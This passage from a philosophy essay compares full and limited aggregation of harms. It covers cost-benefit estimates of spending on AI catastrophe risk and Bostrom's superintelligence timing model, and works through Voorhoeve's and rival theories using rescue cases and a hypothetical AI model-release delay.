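The public was appalled, and the commission abandoned the formula. Its next list sorted treatments into categories and put those that prevent death near the top. Defenders of the method blamed bad data, and some of the cost estimates were poor. People who laughed at the ranking may also have pictured one capped tooth against one appendectomy, when the formula was comparing 150 capped teeth with one appendectomy. But better data would only have changed how many capped teeth it took to match an appendectomy. A method that adds every stake will always put capping teeth first if it is cheap enough, and the commission's critics rejected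 the idea that any number of capped teeth could outweigh a life.

### What to spend on preventing AI catastrophes

For larger risks, the same method favours far more caution. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more spending on preventing nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters. They think a democracy should not rely on the argument from *longtermism*, the view that effects on the distant future matter enormously, because it would have the present generation make extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in the risk of extinction. A government that counts only what its own citizens would pay avoids this problem and can still justify spending huge sums. If a measure cut by one in a thousand the chance that all 300 million residents of the invented country die, it would prevent 300,000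 expected deaths, worth about $4.3 trillion at the current official VSL.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) tries to work out a budget. He points out that if a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the roughly $85,000 that the American economy produces per person in a year. He compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in the face of a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

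In Jones's baseline model, AI poses a 1% risk of extinction over ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending one year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Optimal spending in this model is 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. Jones also ran ten million simulations with different assumptions about the size of the risk, the effectiveness of spending and the value of life. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP across these runs, although it was zero in a third of them.

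These recommendations, from the March 2025 version of the paper, are hard to reconcile with the valuation they start from. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years adds up to 1.58 years of GDP, or about $134,000 per person. That lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 per person at $10 million per life. The model seems to mismatch units, setting a share of ten years' income against a value of life measured in single years' consumption. Jones's test says to spend nothing if the effectiveness of spending, multiplied by what people would pay to remove the removable risk, is less than 1. He gets 3. Measuring both income and consumption by the decade gives 0.3, which makes the best baseline budget zero.

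His first calculation still holds, and it gives a usable test. Spending 1% of GDP for ten years costs about $8,500 per person. At $10 million per life, that spending is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by at least 0.085 percentage points. The willingness to pay is enormous, but how much a government should spend depends on how much the money would lower the risk, and nobody has good evidence about that.

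### How much risk AI's benefits would justify

Jones's earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), also counts the benefits of AI. He imagines an AI that makes consumption grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance of ending humanity each year it runs. A year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. The expected loss from running the AI for another year is therefore 1% of six years' consumption, or 6% of one year's consumption. The gain is 10%, so running it is worthwhile at first. As people get richer, they value a year of life more, and once it is worth ten years' consumption they should switch the AI off.

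When that point arrives depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With logarithmic utility, under which each doubling of consumption is equally good, society should run the AI for 40 years and become 55 times richer, accepting a 33% chance of extinction. If the value of extra consumption falls off faster (with a coefficient of relative risk aversion of 2), society should stop after four and a half years, when the cumulative risk is 4%. If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, society should never start, even with logarithmic utility.

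In a second model, the AI carries a single risk of extinction at the start, and Jones calculates the largest risk worth taking. With a coefficient of 2 and growth of 10% a year, it is 4.9%. Even infinite consumption would raise it only to 7.1%, because there is a limit to how much a person can gain from consumption. But if the AI also halves the death rate, doubling life expectancy from 100 years to 200, the acceptable risk rises to 29%. Longer lives are measured in the same units as extinction, so the diminishing returns of wealth don't apply to them. When stakes are added up this way, the strongest reason to develop AI quickly is therefore that it could help people live longer.

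### Bostrom on when to launch

The philosopher Nick Bostrom builds an argument on that reason in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He asks when people alive today should want *superintelligence*, AI far more capable than any human. He compares launching it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, since everyone alive will die of something unless medicine improves radically.

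He first compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without it, people have 40 years left on average. With it, he assumes medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of 1/0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, or when x is below about 97%.

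The general formula also allows for the quality of life. Let m₀ and m₁ be the annual death rates before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ the quality of life before and after. Launching is then better if

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁)/(q₁ × m₀).

If quality of life stays the same and the gain is only 20 years, from 40 to 60, the limit is 1 − 40/60, or 33%. Doubling the quality of life as well would raise the limit to 67%. Most of the 97% therefore comes from the assumption that superintelligence would nearly abolish ageing.

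Never launching is a poor alternative to compare with, because one could also wait until the technology is safer. In Bostrom's basic model of delay, the risk starts at p₀ and safety research reduces it by a constant fraction each year, while people go on dying at the rate m₀. If r is the continuous rate at which the risk falls, the best waiting time is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)],

or zero if the expression in square brackets is 1 or less. In words, it pays to wait as long as another year reduces the chance of catastrophe by more than the share of people who would die in that year and so miss a successful launch. Starting from a risk of 50%, the formula gives these results.

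| Annual reduction in risk | Best delay | Risk remaining at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | 50% |
| 5% | 8.8 years | 32% |
| 20% | 7.3 years | 10% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |

The best delay is longest when safety improves at a moderate pace. If research achieves almost nothing, people die during the wait with little gain in safety, and if research works very fast, a short delay is enough.

Several refinements change the length of the best delay but not the overall pattern. Waiting usually becomes more attractive if people care less about the distant future, because the centuries of extra life count for less, or if each additional year is worth less to someone who already has many. A better life after the launch favours speed. Bostrom also separates the time before the technology exists from the time after, and assumes that researchers learn fastest once they have the real system to study.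 The best plan is then often to develop it quickly and pause for months or a few years before releasing it widely. If tests can reveal how dangerous the system is, he recommends launching early if it keeps passing and waiting if it keeps failing, instead of setting a date.

The models share some strong assumptions. They count only people who already exist and only the length and quality of their lives, and they treat the launch date as if someone could simply set it. Their answers also depend largely on the rate of safety progress, which is a guess. Bostrom says the models don't imply any particular policy, and he lists ways a real pause could backfire, such as pushing the work into secret programmes or less cooperative countries. He also notes that the old and the sick gain most from speed.

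### Counting the deaths that delay fails to prevent

According to the paper, 170,000 people die every day. That is about 5.2 million a month, or roughly 6 in every 10,000 people alive. If delaying a technology by a month also delayed preventing all of those deaths by a month, the loss of life would far exceed anything else on the list. The loss would be extremely diffuse, because almost nobody who died that month would ever know that an earlier launch might have saved them.

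However, only deaths that the technology would have prevented count. At the world's average death rate, about 180,000 residents of the release-delay country die in a month, while the testing prevents 30 expected deaths. If releasing the new assistant a month sooner would have saved one in every 6,000 of those who die, the delay leads to as many deaths as it prevents.

That threshold is low, but it isn't obvious that a routine upgrade meets it. As with the cures that Amodei expects, delaying the model leads to deaths only if patients then wait longer for treatment, and Bostrom himself expects AI systems short of superintelligence to reduce death rates only slowly. Someone who cites the 170,000 against a particular delay therefore needs to estimate what fraction of them the delay affects. For most safety measures so far, that fraction is probably very close to zero.

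### Killing 97% for certain

In a footnote, Bostrom allows a second reading of the risk x, as the expected fraction of humanity that dies at launch. A reader soon pointed out an implication. Suppose that a launch would certainly kill 97% of people and give the other 3% lives of 1,400 years. Average life expectancy would be 0.03 × 1,400, or 42 years, which is more than 40, so the launch is better under the simple model. Almost everybody would call it an atrocity. Yet it has the same total as a gamble with a 97% chance of killing everyone, and it is better in one way, because the survivors could have children and carry on human history. Anyone who cares even slightly about that should think the gamble worse than the atrocity.

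Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only when life expectancy rises, not which risks are acceptable, and that it leaves out how the years are distributed. He added that killing people may differ morally from allowing a technology to develop, even if the results are the same. And although choosing the victims at random would give everyone equal chances, the outcomes would be radically unequal, which some egalitarians object to. His critic answered that the more elaborate models have the same problem with smaller numbers. In the table above, a risk that falls by 5% a year leads to a launch with a 32% chance of killing everyone, which the model treats as equivalent to killing 32% of people for certain.

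The reply is reasonable, but the sum of life-years leaves out every feature Bostrom appeals to, so it can't settle whether to launch. Jones similarly concedes that his own model treats the death of 10% of the population as equivalent to a 10% chance of extinction. Harsanyi's third premise leads to this equivalence more generally. If the victims are chosen by lot, each person faces the same odds either way, so the premise requires society to be indifferent. Anyone who sees a difference must either reject the premise or say that people care about more than their own survival.

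### Adding future people

Many people do care about more than that, and some full aggregators count everyone who might ever live, which makes the total vastly larger. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) examines a 2013 calculation in which Bostrom supposed that a billion people could live on Earth at any one time for another billion years. That makes 10¹⁶ future lives of a hundred years each. Lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then save 100 million lives in expectation, and a month's inconvenience for 200 million users would look negligible by comparison.

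Thorstad, a philosopher, argues that such calculations make three mistakes. One is to confuse the risk in a single century with the risk over all of them. Humanity would have to survive ten million centuries to produce those 10¹⁶ lives. To have even a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of that, it would need to reduce the risk to about two in a million per century. Many longtermists put this century's risk at 15 to 20%, so the supposedly tiny reduction is enormous, and most of it lies in centuries that people alive today can hardly influence.

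The next mistake is to ignore other dangers, since people saved from an AI catastrophe in this century may be killed by something else in the next. If humanity faces a 20% risk of extinction in every century, it can expect to survive only about four more. With ten billion lives per century, that makes 40 billion future lives. William MacAskill reached 5 × 10¹⁶ by assuming the same population for 500 million years.

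Thorstad shows how much this can matter with a proposal by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie to spend $250 billion on reducing the risk of biological catastrophe by 1%. Their most favourable estimate of that risk gave a cost of between 12.5 cents and $5 per year of life saved. Allowing for a total risk of 20% per century raises the cost to between $50 and $200, and if the money reduces the danger only in the present century, it is between $250 and $1,000. For comparison, good global health charities save a year of life for about $100. (This turns a common argument upside down. The more dangerous the world is in general, the less it is worth to remove any one danger.)

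His last correction is that there may be far fewer future people than the planet, or the galaxy, can support, which is the number longtermists tend to assume. Birth rates have fallen below replacement level in most rich countries and are falling elsewhere. Demographic projections by Michael Geruso and Dean Spears suggest that if this continues, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born. Counting them would make extinction three or four times worse than the loss of the eight billion people alive now, a large difference but not an astronomical one.

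The hypothetical attack in the release-delay case would leave 99.9% of residents alive, so the far future is not at stake. Counting future people could still change the verdict. At $10 million per life, the measure would pass if its benefit were only a third larger, and including the children the thirty victims would have had might well add that much.

The corrections are persuasive about what will probably happen, but full aggregation averages over all possible futures, and unlikely ones can dominate the result. Extinction risk may be high now and fall permanently after a dangerous period, a possibility that Thorstad largely sets aside in this paper. If there is even a one-in-a-thousand chance that MacAskill's 5 × 10¹⁶ people will live provided humanity survives this century, they add 5 × 10¹³ expected lives, more than a thousand times the 40 billion in the corrected estimate. The total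 stays modest only if we are almost certain that the future will be short or sparsely populated, and projections of birth rates can't make us that certain.

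## Setting aside stakes that are too small to compete

Critics of Oregon's ranking thought that no number of capped teeth could outweigh a life. That conviction is hard to turn into a rule, because the rule must stop small losses from adding up to outweigh a death while still allowing many deaths, or many cases of paralysis, to outweigh a single death. Philosophers have mostly studied this problem using cases in which every loss is certain, since uncertain losses raise further difficulties.

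### Comparing people one at a time

The simplest such rule is no aggregation. John Taurek defended a version of it in *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977). Suppose a rescuer can save either Ann or both Bob and Carol from death. Bob and Carol each have as much to lose as Ann, but no one person would suffer both of their losses. Taurek concluded that the rescuer has no reason to prefer the larger group, and said he himself would toss a coin.

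Taurek also argued that a stranger may sometimes prevent the smaller of two losses. He reasoned that if Y may save his own arm instead of X's life, a stranger may also choose what is best for Y. Parfit replied in *Innumerate Ethics* (1978) that few people would accept this step without further argument. Most of us think that people may favour themselves in ways that a bystander may not favour them.

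Scanlon also compares claims one to one, because he thinks an act must be justifiable to each person it affects and each person may object only on her own behalf. But he wants to avoid the coin toss. Ann's and Bob's claims are equally strong, so they balance. If the rescuer may still decide exactly as she would have without Carol there, Carol can complain that her life makes no difference to the decision. Scanlon therefore lets Carol's claim break the tie.

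Zhang (2024), in *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation*, finds Scanlon's argument unconvincing. A lottery that gave the pair a two-thirds chance would also let Carol make a difference. And the argument implies that Carol's complaint is no stronger when she is one of a billion people than when she is one of two, although saving Ann instead seems much worse in the larger case.

Tie-breaking doesn't help when the losses are unequal. If the rescuer compares the one death with each case of paraplegia separately, the death is the greater loss in every comparison, so she must save the one person even if a million others become paraplegic. Most people find that too strict, as they do with the million broken legs.

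*Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize* (Voorhoeve, 2015) reports an online survey of 532 people, mainly philosophy students and members of a philosophers' mailing list. Respondents were asked whether there was any number of cases of paraplegia that should take priority over saving a young adult's life, and then the same about mild headaches lasting a day.

| | Yes for headaches | No for headaches |
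|---|---|---|
| **Yes for paraplegia** | 4.1% | 63.9% |
| **No for paraplegia** | 0.8% | 31.2% |

Nearly two thirds of respondents wanted numbers to count in one case and not in the other. Almost a third rejected both trades, so the strict view has more support than its reputation among philosophers suggests. The sample can't show what the general public thinks, and people interested in the question were probably more likely to answer.

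### Voorhoeve's procedure

Scanlon himself suggested a compromise, which is to count numbers only when the lesser harm is serious enough to be "relevant" to the greater one. Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, turned this into a theory he calls Aggregate Relevant Claims. It works as follows:

1. List everyone whose well-being is at stake and rate the strength of each person's claim. A claim is stronger the more she would gain from help, and the worse off she would be without it.
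2. For each claim, find the strongest claim that competes with it.
3. Drop the claim if it is too weak beside that competitor.
4. Add up the strengths of the remaining claims for each option.
5. Choose the option with the largest sum.

Suppose, for illustration, that a claim is relevant if it is at least a tenth as strong as its strongest competitor.

| Loss | Strength of the claim to avoid it | Relevant to a death? | Relevant to a lost limb? |
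|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 100 | yes | yes |
| Loss of a limb | 17 | yes | yes |
| Loss of a finger | 3 | no | yes |
| Headache | 0.001 | no | no |

If a rescuer can save either one person from death or six people from losing a limb, the lost limbs count, and together they outweigh the death by 102 to 100. If the alternative is instead to spare a billion people a headache, the headaches are set aside and she must save the life. Under full aggregation, the headaches would total a million and easily outweigh the death.

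Steuwer, in *Aggregation, Balancing, and Respect for the Claims of Individuals*, considers two ways to get the same results by adjusting the numbers and adding everything as usual, but both have problems. The first gives death an infinite value, so no number of headaches could outweigh a death, but neither could any number of cases of paraplegia. The second puts a ceiling on the total value of preventing any one kind of harm. A million headaches would then never add up to a death, but the ceiling would also apply to serious harms. Once enough people faced a severe disability, saving one more of them would add almost no value, and a rescuer should prefer to cure somebody's headache.

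### What makes a claim relevant

The cut-off of one tenth is arbitrary, and a defender of the theory needs a better reason for dropping a claim than that it is small. Frances Kamm offers one using a case in which a rescuer can save A's life, or save B's life and also cure C's sore throat. She thinks it would be disrespectful to A to let a sore throat decide who lives. According to Tomlin's *On Limited Aggregation* (2017), she also thinks it disrespectful to let someone die in order to help people facing paraplegia, but not in order to help people facing quadriplegia.

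Voorhoeve proposes a test that is easier to apply. A person's claim to avoid a smaller loss is relevant if she would be permitted to prevent that loss instead of a stranger's larger one. For example, someone about to become paraplegic may use his only medicine on himself, even though a stranger will die without it. Giving it to the stranger would be admirable, but it is not his duty. Nobody may let a stranger die to avoid a headache, so headaches are irrelevant when weighed against deaths.

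Both Taurek and Voorhoeve start from what people may do for themselves, but Voorhoeve needs only the weaker conclusion that Y's arm should count, not that a stranger may save it instead of X's life. Steuwer uses the same test to explain why someone with a headache would have no complaint if a rescuer ignored her. She would not have been allowed to put her own headache first, so she can hardly object when someone with no special concern for her doesn't either.

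Zhang objects that the test can give the wrong answer when people have made promises. Suppose many people have each solemnly promised B to save his life, even if she loses both arms doing so. None of them may now choose her arms over his life, so the test treats their arms as irrelevant and absurdly implies that a rescuer should save B however many people lose their arms. Voorhoeve could reply that the test should ignore such promises, since it concerns what a person owes a stranger. That reply seems fair, although it makes the test about an imaginary choice rather than the one the person actually faces.

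Zhang's own explanation is that a serious value can *disable* a trivial reason, so that the reason has no force in that context. He compares two people who each destroy a Rembrandt. A struggling parent sells the painting to a buyer known to want to destroy it, because her family needs the money. She may have misjudged how much the painting matters, but she has a real reason. The other person folds up the canvas to steady a wobbly table, and has not understood what kind of value the painting has. For Zhang, letting someone die to prevent headaches is a mistake of the second kind. He accepts that enough headaches may be worse in total than a death, but denies that this justifies letting the person die.

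This is a good description of why the trade seems wrong, but it leaves unclear which losses are like the wobbly table, and whether losing a month's wages is one of them. Voorhoeve's test at least gives people a question they can try to answer.

John Halstead's more basic objection is that one can always modify a theory until it fits common sense, and that the modifications are *ad hoc* unless they have independent justification. Voorhoeve replies that moral philosophers normally test principles against both particular judgments and deeper ideals, and that his principle fits both. *On the Moral Importance of Numbers* argues that Voorhoeve's rationale relies on one reading of what it means to compare people separately, without acknowledging that there are others. This criticism challenges his appeal to deeper ideals, even if the judgments about headaches and paraplegia are secure.

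### A circle of choices

Suppose that a lifeboat crew can reach only one of three groups. One has a single person who will otherwise die, another has six people who will each lose a limb, and the last has forty people who will each lose a finger. With the strengths given above, Voorhoeve's procedure produces a circle when the crew compares two groups at a time:

- Between the dying person and the six limbs, save the limbs, by 102 to 100.
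- Between the six limbs and the forty fingers, save the fingers, by 120 to 102.
- Between the forty fingers and the dying person, save the dying person, because the fingers are irrelevant to a death.

If all three groups are within reach, the procedure does give an answer. It sets aside the fingers because they compete with a death, so the crew should save the limbs. But if the dying person had not been there, the crew should have saved the fingers. His presence changes which of the other two groups they should help, even though they don't help him in either case. This violates the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, the principle that adding an option should not change the choice between the existing options.

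The circle can also cause trouble when options arrive one after another. Suppose the crew are heading for the dying person when they hear about the six limbs and turn to save those instead. Once the dying person is out of reach, they hear about the forty fingers and turn again. Each turn is correct under the procedure, but the crew end up saving fingers when they could have saved a life, which the procedure forbids in a direct comparison. Privitera (2017), in *Aggregate Relevant Claims in Rescue Cases?*, argues that because Voorhoeve's theory requires cyclic choices, he has not solved the problems it faces.

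Kamm and Voorhoeve answer that the dying person is not an irrelevant alternative, because saving fingers when he could be saved disrespects him, while saving limbs does not. When he is absent, saving the fingers disrespects nobody. On this view, "save the fingers and abandon a dying person" and "save the fingers when nobody is dying" are different options, so the circle disappears.

Tomlin, a critic of the theory in other respects, finds replies of this kind convincing and points out that even a utilitarian can choose in a circle. Suppose she has a prize to give and compares three candidates, A, B and C, two at a time. Other people's happiness favours A over B, B over C, and A over C, but C would be desperately unhappy to lose to A in particular. So she should choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. Nobody thinks her irrational, since C's unhappiness is a real difference between the choices.

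The reply works if disrespect is also a real difference. Anyone can remove a circle from any theory by describing the options more finely, so the finer description needs some justification besides removing the circle. The reply also helps only those making a claim about what a rescuer ought to do. Temkin believes that the *outcome* with a death is worse than the outcome with any number of trivial harms, so he has to say that "worse than" can itself form a circle, which is much harder to believe.

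### An impossibility result

Economists have shown more generally why it is difficult to rank outcomes in this way. Fleurbaey and Tungodden (2010), in *The tyranny of non-aggregation versus the tyranny of aggregation in social choices*, prove that no consistent ranking can satisfy a short list of conditions, each of which sounds modest:

- Tiny gains to well-off people, however many they are, never justify a much larger sacrifice by the worst-off.
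- Large gains to enough well-off people can justify a tiny sacrifice by the worst-off.
- Copying the whole population, so that there are two or ten of everyone, doesn't change which outcome is better.
- An outcome is better if everyone is better off in it.
- Moving some well-being from a better-off person to a worse-off one, without reversing their positions, doesn't make things worse.

A simplified version of the reasoning shows where the conflict comes from. Imagine one badly-off woman and a large crowd of well-off people. By the second condition, she should give up a very small amount so that some of the crowd can gain a lot. Repeat this with other members of the crowd until her small sacrifices add up to a large one. Now spread the crowd's gains more evenly, so that everyone in it gains only a tiny amount. By the last condition, that is no worse. She has now made a large sacrifice for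 tiny gains to many people, which the first condition forbids. Copying the population helps to ensure that the crowd is large enough. (It also copies the woman, so a full proof has to be more careful.)

Anyone who keeps both the protection for the worst-off and the copying condition has to accept *maximin*, which requires always doing as much as possible for the worst-off. Under maximin, a tiny gain to the worst-off person justifies a heavy sacrifice by any number of others. That is why Fleurbaey and Tungodden speak of two tyrannies.

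The result does not refute Voorhoeve's theory, because the theory is about what to choose, not which outcomes are better, and the choices it recommends don't form a consistent ranking. But the result shows that he could not have avoided the circle by using better numbers. People who want to stop trivial gains to others from outweighing the claims of the worst-off, without giving the worst-off absolute priority, have to give up something else that looks reasonable.

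### Adding people to a group

Tomlin raises a different problem. Philosophers had mostly discussed groups in which everyone faces the same loss, but in real groups people face different losses. It then isn't clear which claim is the "strongest competing claim" for deciding relevance, and both obvious readings have strange results.

One reading compares each claim with the strongest claim on the other side. When one dying person is weighed against six limbs, the limbs win by 102 to 100. Now suppose one person who will lose a finger joins the dying person's group, and a billion such people join the other group. The single finger counts because it competes only with limbs, but the billion fingers are set aside because they compete with a death. The dying person's group now wins by 103 to 102, even though the other group gained a billion times as many people facing the same loss.

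The appeal to respect doesn't help here. The crew were already going to save the six limbs instead of the dying person, and this was not disrespectful. It is hard to see how that choice becomes disrespectful when a billion other people also benefit.

The other reading compares each claim with the strongest claim *anywhere*. Suppose the crew are on their way to save the forty fingers, having correctly preferred them to the six limbs, and learn that the group also includes a dying person. Fingers are irrelevant to a death, so they no longer count, which leaves 100 for the dying person against 102 for the six limbs. Learning about the dying person therefore makes the crew turn away from that group and go to save the limbs instead.

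Tomlin tried more complicated readings, and they failed too. On one of them, a claim counts if it is at least as strong as some other relevant claim. The dying person then loses to the forty fingers as soon as someone who will lose a finger joins his side, because the newcomer's claim makes all the fingers relevant. Tomlin suspects that no reading can both give equal claims equal weight and guarantee that adding someone to a group never counts against that group.

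Horton's *Always Aggregate* (2018) extended the attack from Voorhoeve's theory to limited aggregation in general. His argument is easiest to follow using the hospital setting from Hart's *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma* (2024), in which the hospital can treat only one of two wards. At first, Ward 1 has a dying man and Ward 2 has forty people who will each lose a finger, so every limited aggregationist would treat Ward 1. Then thirteen more patients arrive, each about to lose a limb, and seven go to Ward 1 and six to Ward 2.

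| | Ward 1 | Ward 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Will die | 1 | 0 |
| Will lose a limb | 7 | 6 |
| Will lose a finger | 0 | 40 |

Ward 1 has gained more patients than Ward 2, and all the new patients face the same loss, so it seems that the hospital should still treat Ward 1. But the six limbs in Ward 2 outweigh the dying man (102 to 100), and the forty fingers in Ward 2 outweigh the seven limbs in Ward 1 (120 to 119), so it also seems that the hospital should switch to Ward 2. A limited aggregationist has to reject one of these arguments. A full aggregationist avoids the conflict by adding up all the losses. He prefers Ward 2 throughout, and would have left the man to die to save forty fingers even before the new patients arrived.

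Hart replies that limited aggregationists can't accept the second argument anyway, because it leads to a contradiction. One can also compare the dying man with the forty fingers, and the seven limbs with the six, and Ward 1 then wins both comparisons. If winning both were enough, the hospital would have to prioritize each ward over the other. Hart therefore gives up the principle that two winners must still win when combined. He thinks this is no stranger than a football team losing despite having the better player in every position, since in both cases the parts affect one another.

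That defeats the claim that limited aggregationists face a dilemma, but someone who finds the principle obvious will take the contradiction as a reason to reject limited aggregation instead. Horton tries to show that giving up the principle has unacceptable implications. Suppose that one pair of buttons saves either the dying man or the six limbs in Ward 2, and another pair saves either the seven limbs in Ward 1 or the forty fingers. A rescuer who can reach only one pair at a time should save the six limbs and then the fingers. If her arms were long enough to press two buttons at once, she might be permitted to save everybody in Ward 1 instead, so the dying man's life would depend on the length of her arms.

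Hart answers that she should treat the choices separately however long her arms are, because her choice within one pair of buttons doesn't limit her choice within the other. She faces a single choice between wards only if the buttons are wired together so that saving the six limbs prevents her from saving the seven. The length of her arms then no longer matters, but the man's life now depends on the wiring. He dies if the rescuer can choose freely within each pair, and lives if she has to take each ward as a whole. A defender can say that the wiring, unlike the arms, changes what the rescuer is able to do, though the man might still object.

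### Repairs that disagree about the dying man

Most of the proposed repairs start from Victor Tadros's idea that a claim too weak to count against a death may still count against other claims in the same choice. A billion fingers can then cancel the one finger on the dying person's side, even though they can't count against his life. Hart (2022), in *Tie-breaks and Two Types of Relevance*, calls this local relevance. Under global relevance, a claim either counts in the whole decision or doesn't count at all.

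Local relevance alone doesn't settle the order in which claims should cancel. If the rescuer starts with the strongest claims, then in Kamm's case A's claim to life cancels B's and the rescuer chooses whom to save based on the sore throat, which Kamm wanted to avoid.

Steuwer also starts with the strongest claims, but lets anyone with a strong claim veto a whole type of claim that is irrelevant to hers if counting it would prevent her rescue. This solves both of Tomlin's puzzles. Vetoing claims to save fingers removes them from both sides, so a single finger can't count while a billion are ignored. The dying person among the forty fingers has no reason to veto claims that bring the lifeboat to him. In the hospital case, the dying man vetoes the fingers, and Ward 1 wins with one death and seven limbs against six limbs.

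Zhang instead starts with the strongest claim and works outwards, keeping any claim that is relevant to a competing claim he has already kept and discarding the rest. He then lets claims cancel, starting with the weakest. He discards the sore throat at the first stage, because it isn't relevant to any life. In the hospital, however, he keeps the fingers, because they are relevant to the seven limbs in Ward 1. The fingers outweigh those limbs by 120 to 119 and cancel them. That leaves the dying man against the six limbs, and he loses.

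Zhang defends this kind of result with a case in which fifteen people with a moderate loss join each side. He says each person with a minor loss can then object to being ignored, since her claim is relevant to the newcomers' claims. That complaint is reasonable when the additions are equal, but in the hospital case Ward 1 gains one more patient than Ward 2, and the man the hospital was about to save dies as a result. Hart thinks that allowing such a reversal refutes a theory.

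His own proposal, *Match by Closeness*, is to compare each claim with the most similar relevant claim on the other side. The six limbs in Ward 2 cancel six of the seven in Ward 1. The fingers can outweigh the seventh limb but not the death, so the hospital treats Ward 1. Hart thinks this also gives the losers a better explanation. It is easier to tell someone that she lost a limb because others kept theirs than because others kept their fingers. (He rejects Steuwer's version as well, arguing that it still allows a form of the reversal.)

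Voorhoeve's version also still has defenders. Mann (2026), a doctoral thesis, starts from it, develops it further, and answers prominent objections. But the repairs differ on whether the man in Ward 1 should live, and none is generally accepted. An official who wanted to apply "limited aggregation" to a mixed list of harms would have to choose one of them.

### Thirty named people

These disputes are about choices involving intermediate losses. All versions of limited aggregation agree when one side faces death and everyone on the other side faces only a trivial loss.

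In a variant of the release-delay case, thirty named residents will certainly die if the developer releases the new version now, and all of them will live if it tests for another month. Everyone else is safe either way. Each of the 200 million users still loses $2 from the delay.

Under Voorhoeve's procedure, thirty people each have a claim against death, and 200 million users each have a claim against losing $2. The strongest claim competing with each user's is a claim against death. No user could permissibly let a stranger die to save herself $2, so all 200 million claims are set aside. Only the thirty claims against death remain, so the developer must wait. The answer would be the same with one named person instead of thirty, or with every human being as a user. Refusing to aggregate claims at all leads to the same result, since a claim against death is stronger than any single user's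 claim.

Under full aggregation at $10 million per life, thirty lives are worth $300 million and the users' convenience is worth $400 million, so the developer should release the new version and let thirty people whose names it knows die. Many people who accept cost-benefit analysis for road safety would refuse to follow it here.

The $2 losses can be set aside only if each user actually loses $2. If $2 is an average, some users may lose much more. A freelance programmer might miss a deadline and lose her main client, and it isn't obvious that she would have a duty to accept this to save a stranger. If she has no such duty, her claim is relevant and the developer has to count it. An assessor who wants to set trivial losses aside therefore needs to know the largest losses as well as the typical one.

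Grave losses from waiting count in full. If the delay meant that 31 other named people would die because a treatment came too late, the developer should release now, because releasing would lead to 30 deaths and waiting to 31. If each option led to 30 deaths, the users' convenience would be like the sore throat in Kamm's case. Kamm's reasoning suggests that it should not break the tie, and Zhang explicitly accepts that even very many sore throats should not. Then $400 million of convenience would count for nothing in the choice. That is harder to believe than the verdict about one sore throat, since nobody would live longer if the developer ignored the users.

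A final difficulty is that limited aggregation restricts adding losses across different people, but repeated losses to one person still add up. Suppose a government considers ten thousand measures like this one, each of which saves thirty named people and costs every user $2. Taken separately, every measure is required. Together they cost each user $20,000 and save 300,000 people. Many people think that a person may keep $20,000 even if it could save a stranger's life. If they are right, the users' claims against the whole package are relevant, and they total $4 trillion, or about $13.3 million for each life saved. If a life is valued at $10 million, the government should reject the package even though it was required to adopt every measure in it. Before applying the rule, the government has to decide whether it is judging a single measure or a policy of adopting all such measures.

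## Treating a small chance of a grave harm

In the original release-delay case, unlike the variant with thirty named residents, nobody is certain to die. The extra month raises each resident's chance of survival by only one in ten million. Anyone who wants to set trivial claims aside therefore has to decide whether a claim based on a tiny risk of death is trivial or grave.

Intuitions about small risks of death conflict. Curran imagines that Harry sees a child choking across a road with poor visibility, and nobody else can help. If he crosses, there is a very small risk that a car will kill him, and most people think he must cross anyway. Under Voorhoeve's test, a claim is relevant only if its holder could permissibly put it ahead of the competing claim, so Harry's risk is as irrelevant to the child's likely death as a headache would be. But if a lottery is about to kill eight hundred of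 eight million New Yorkers, each of them faces only a one-in-ten-thousand risk, and hardly anyone would call their claims trivial.

### Judging by each person's prospects

Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, defends judging claims ex ante, so that the strength of a person's claim is the difference an option makes to her expected well-being. A limited aggregationist who accepts this applies Voorhoeve's procedure to claims measured in this way. The approach gives a sensible answer about vaccinating Francis's 100 million children. If the disease is bad enough, the vaccine improves every child's prospects, so no child has a claim against it.

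Judging each claim by the person's risk gives much worse results when one of the people in danger can be identified in advance. Suppose a rescuer can save either Ted, a Californian who will otherwise certainly die, or the eight hundred New Yorkers whom the lottery is about to pick. Each New Yorker has a claim against a one-in-ten-thousand risk, which is presumably irrelevant beside Ted's claim against certain death. On this view, the rescuer should therefore save Ted and let eight hundred people die. Francis also offers a more extreme version, in which a trillion of the quintillion people in the Andromeda galaxy will die unless the rescuer saves them, and Ted will otherwise lose only his left hand. Each Andromedan's risk of death is one in a million, so it seems that the rescuer should save Ted's hand.

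Steuwer has defended saving Ted, at least when the lottery is truly random. He argues that the choice can equally be described as eight million small risks, so describing it as eight hundred deaths already assumes that the ex post view is right. Francis answers that both descriptions are true, so pointing to the deaths does not assume that view.

Less extreme versions of the problem are common in public health. *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"* (John 2014) discusses Geoffrey Rose's observation that saving the greater number can conflict with saving the people most at risk. John thinks the ex ante approach matches our intuitions in many such cases but may be impossible to reconcile with all of them.

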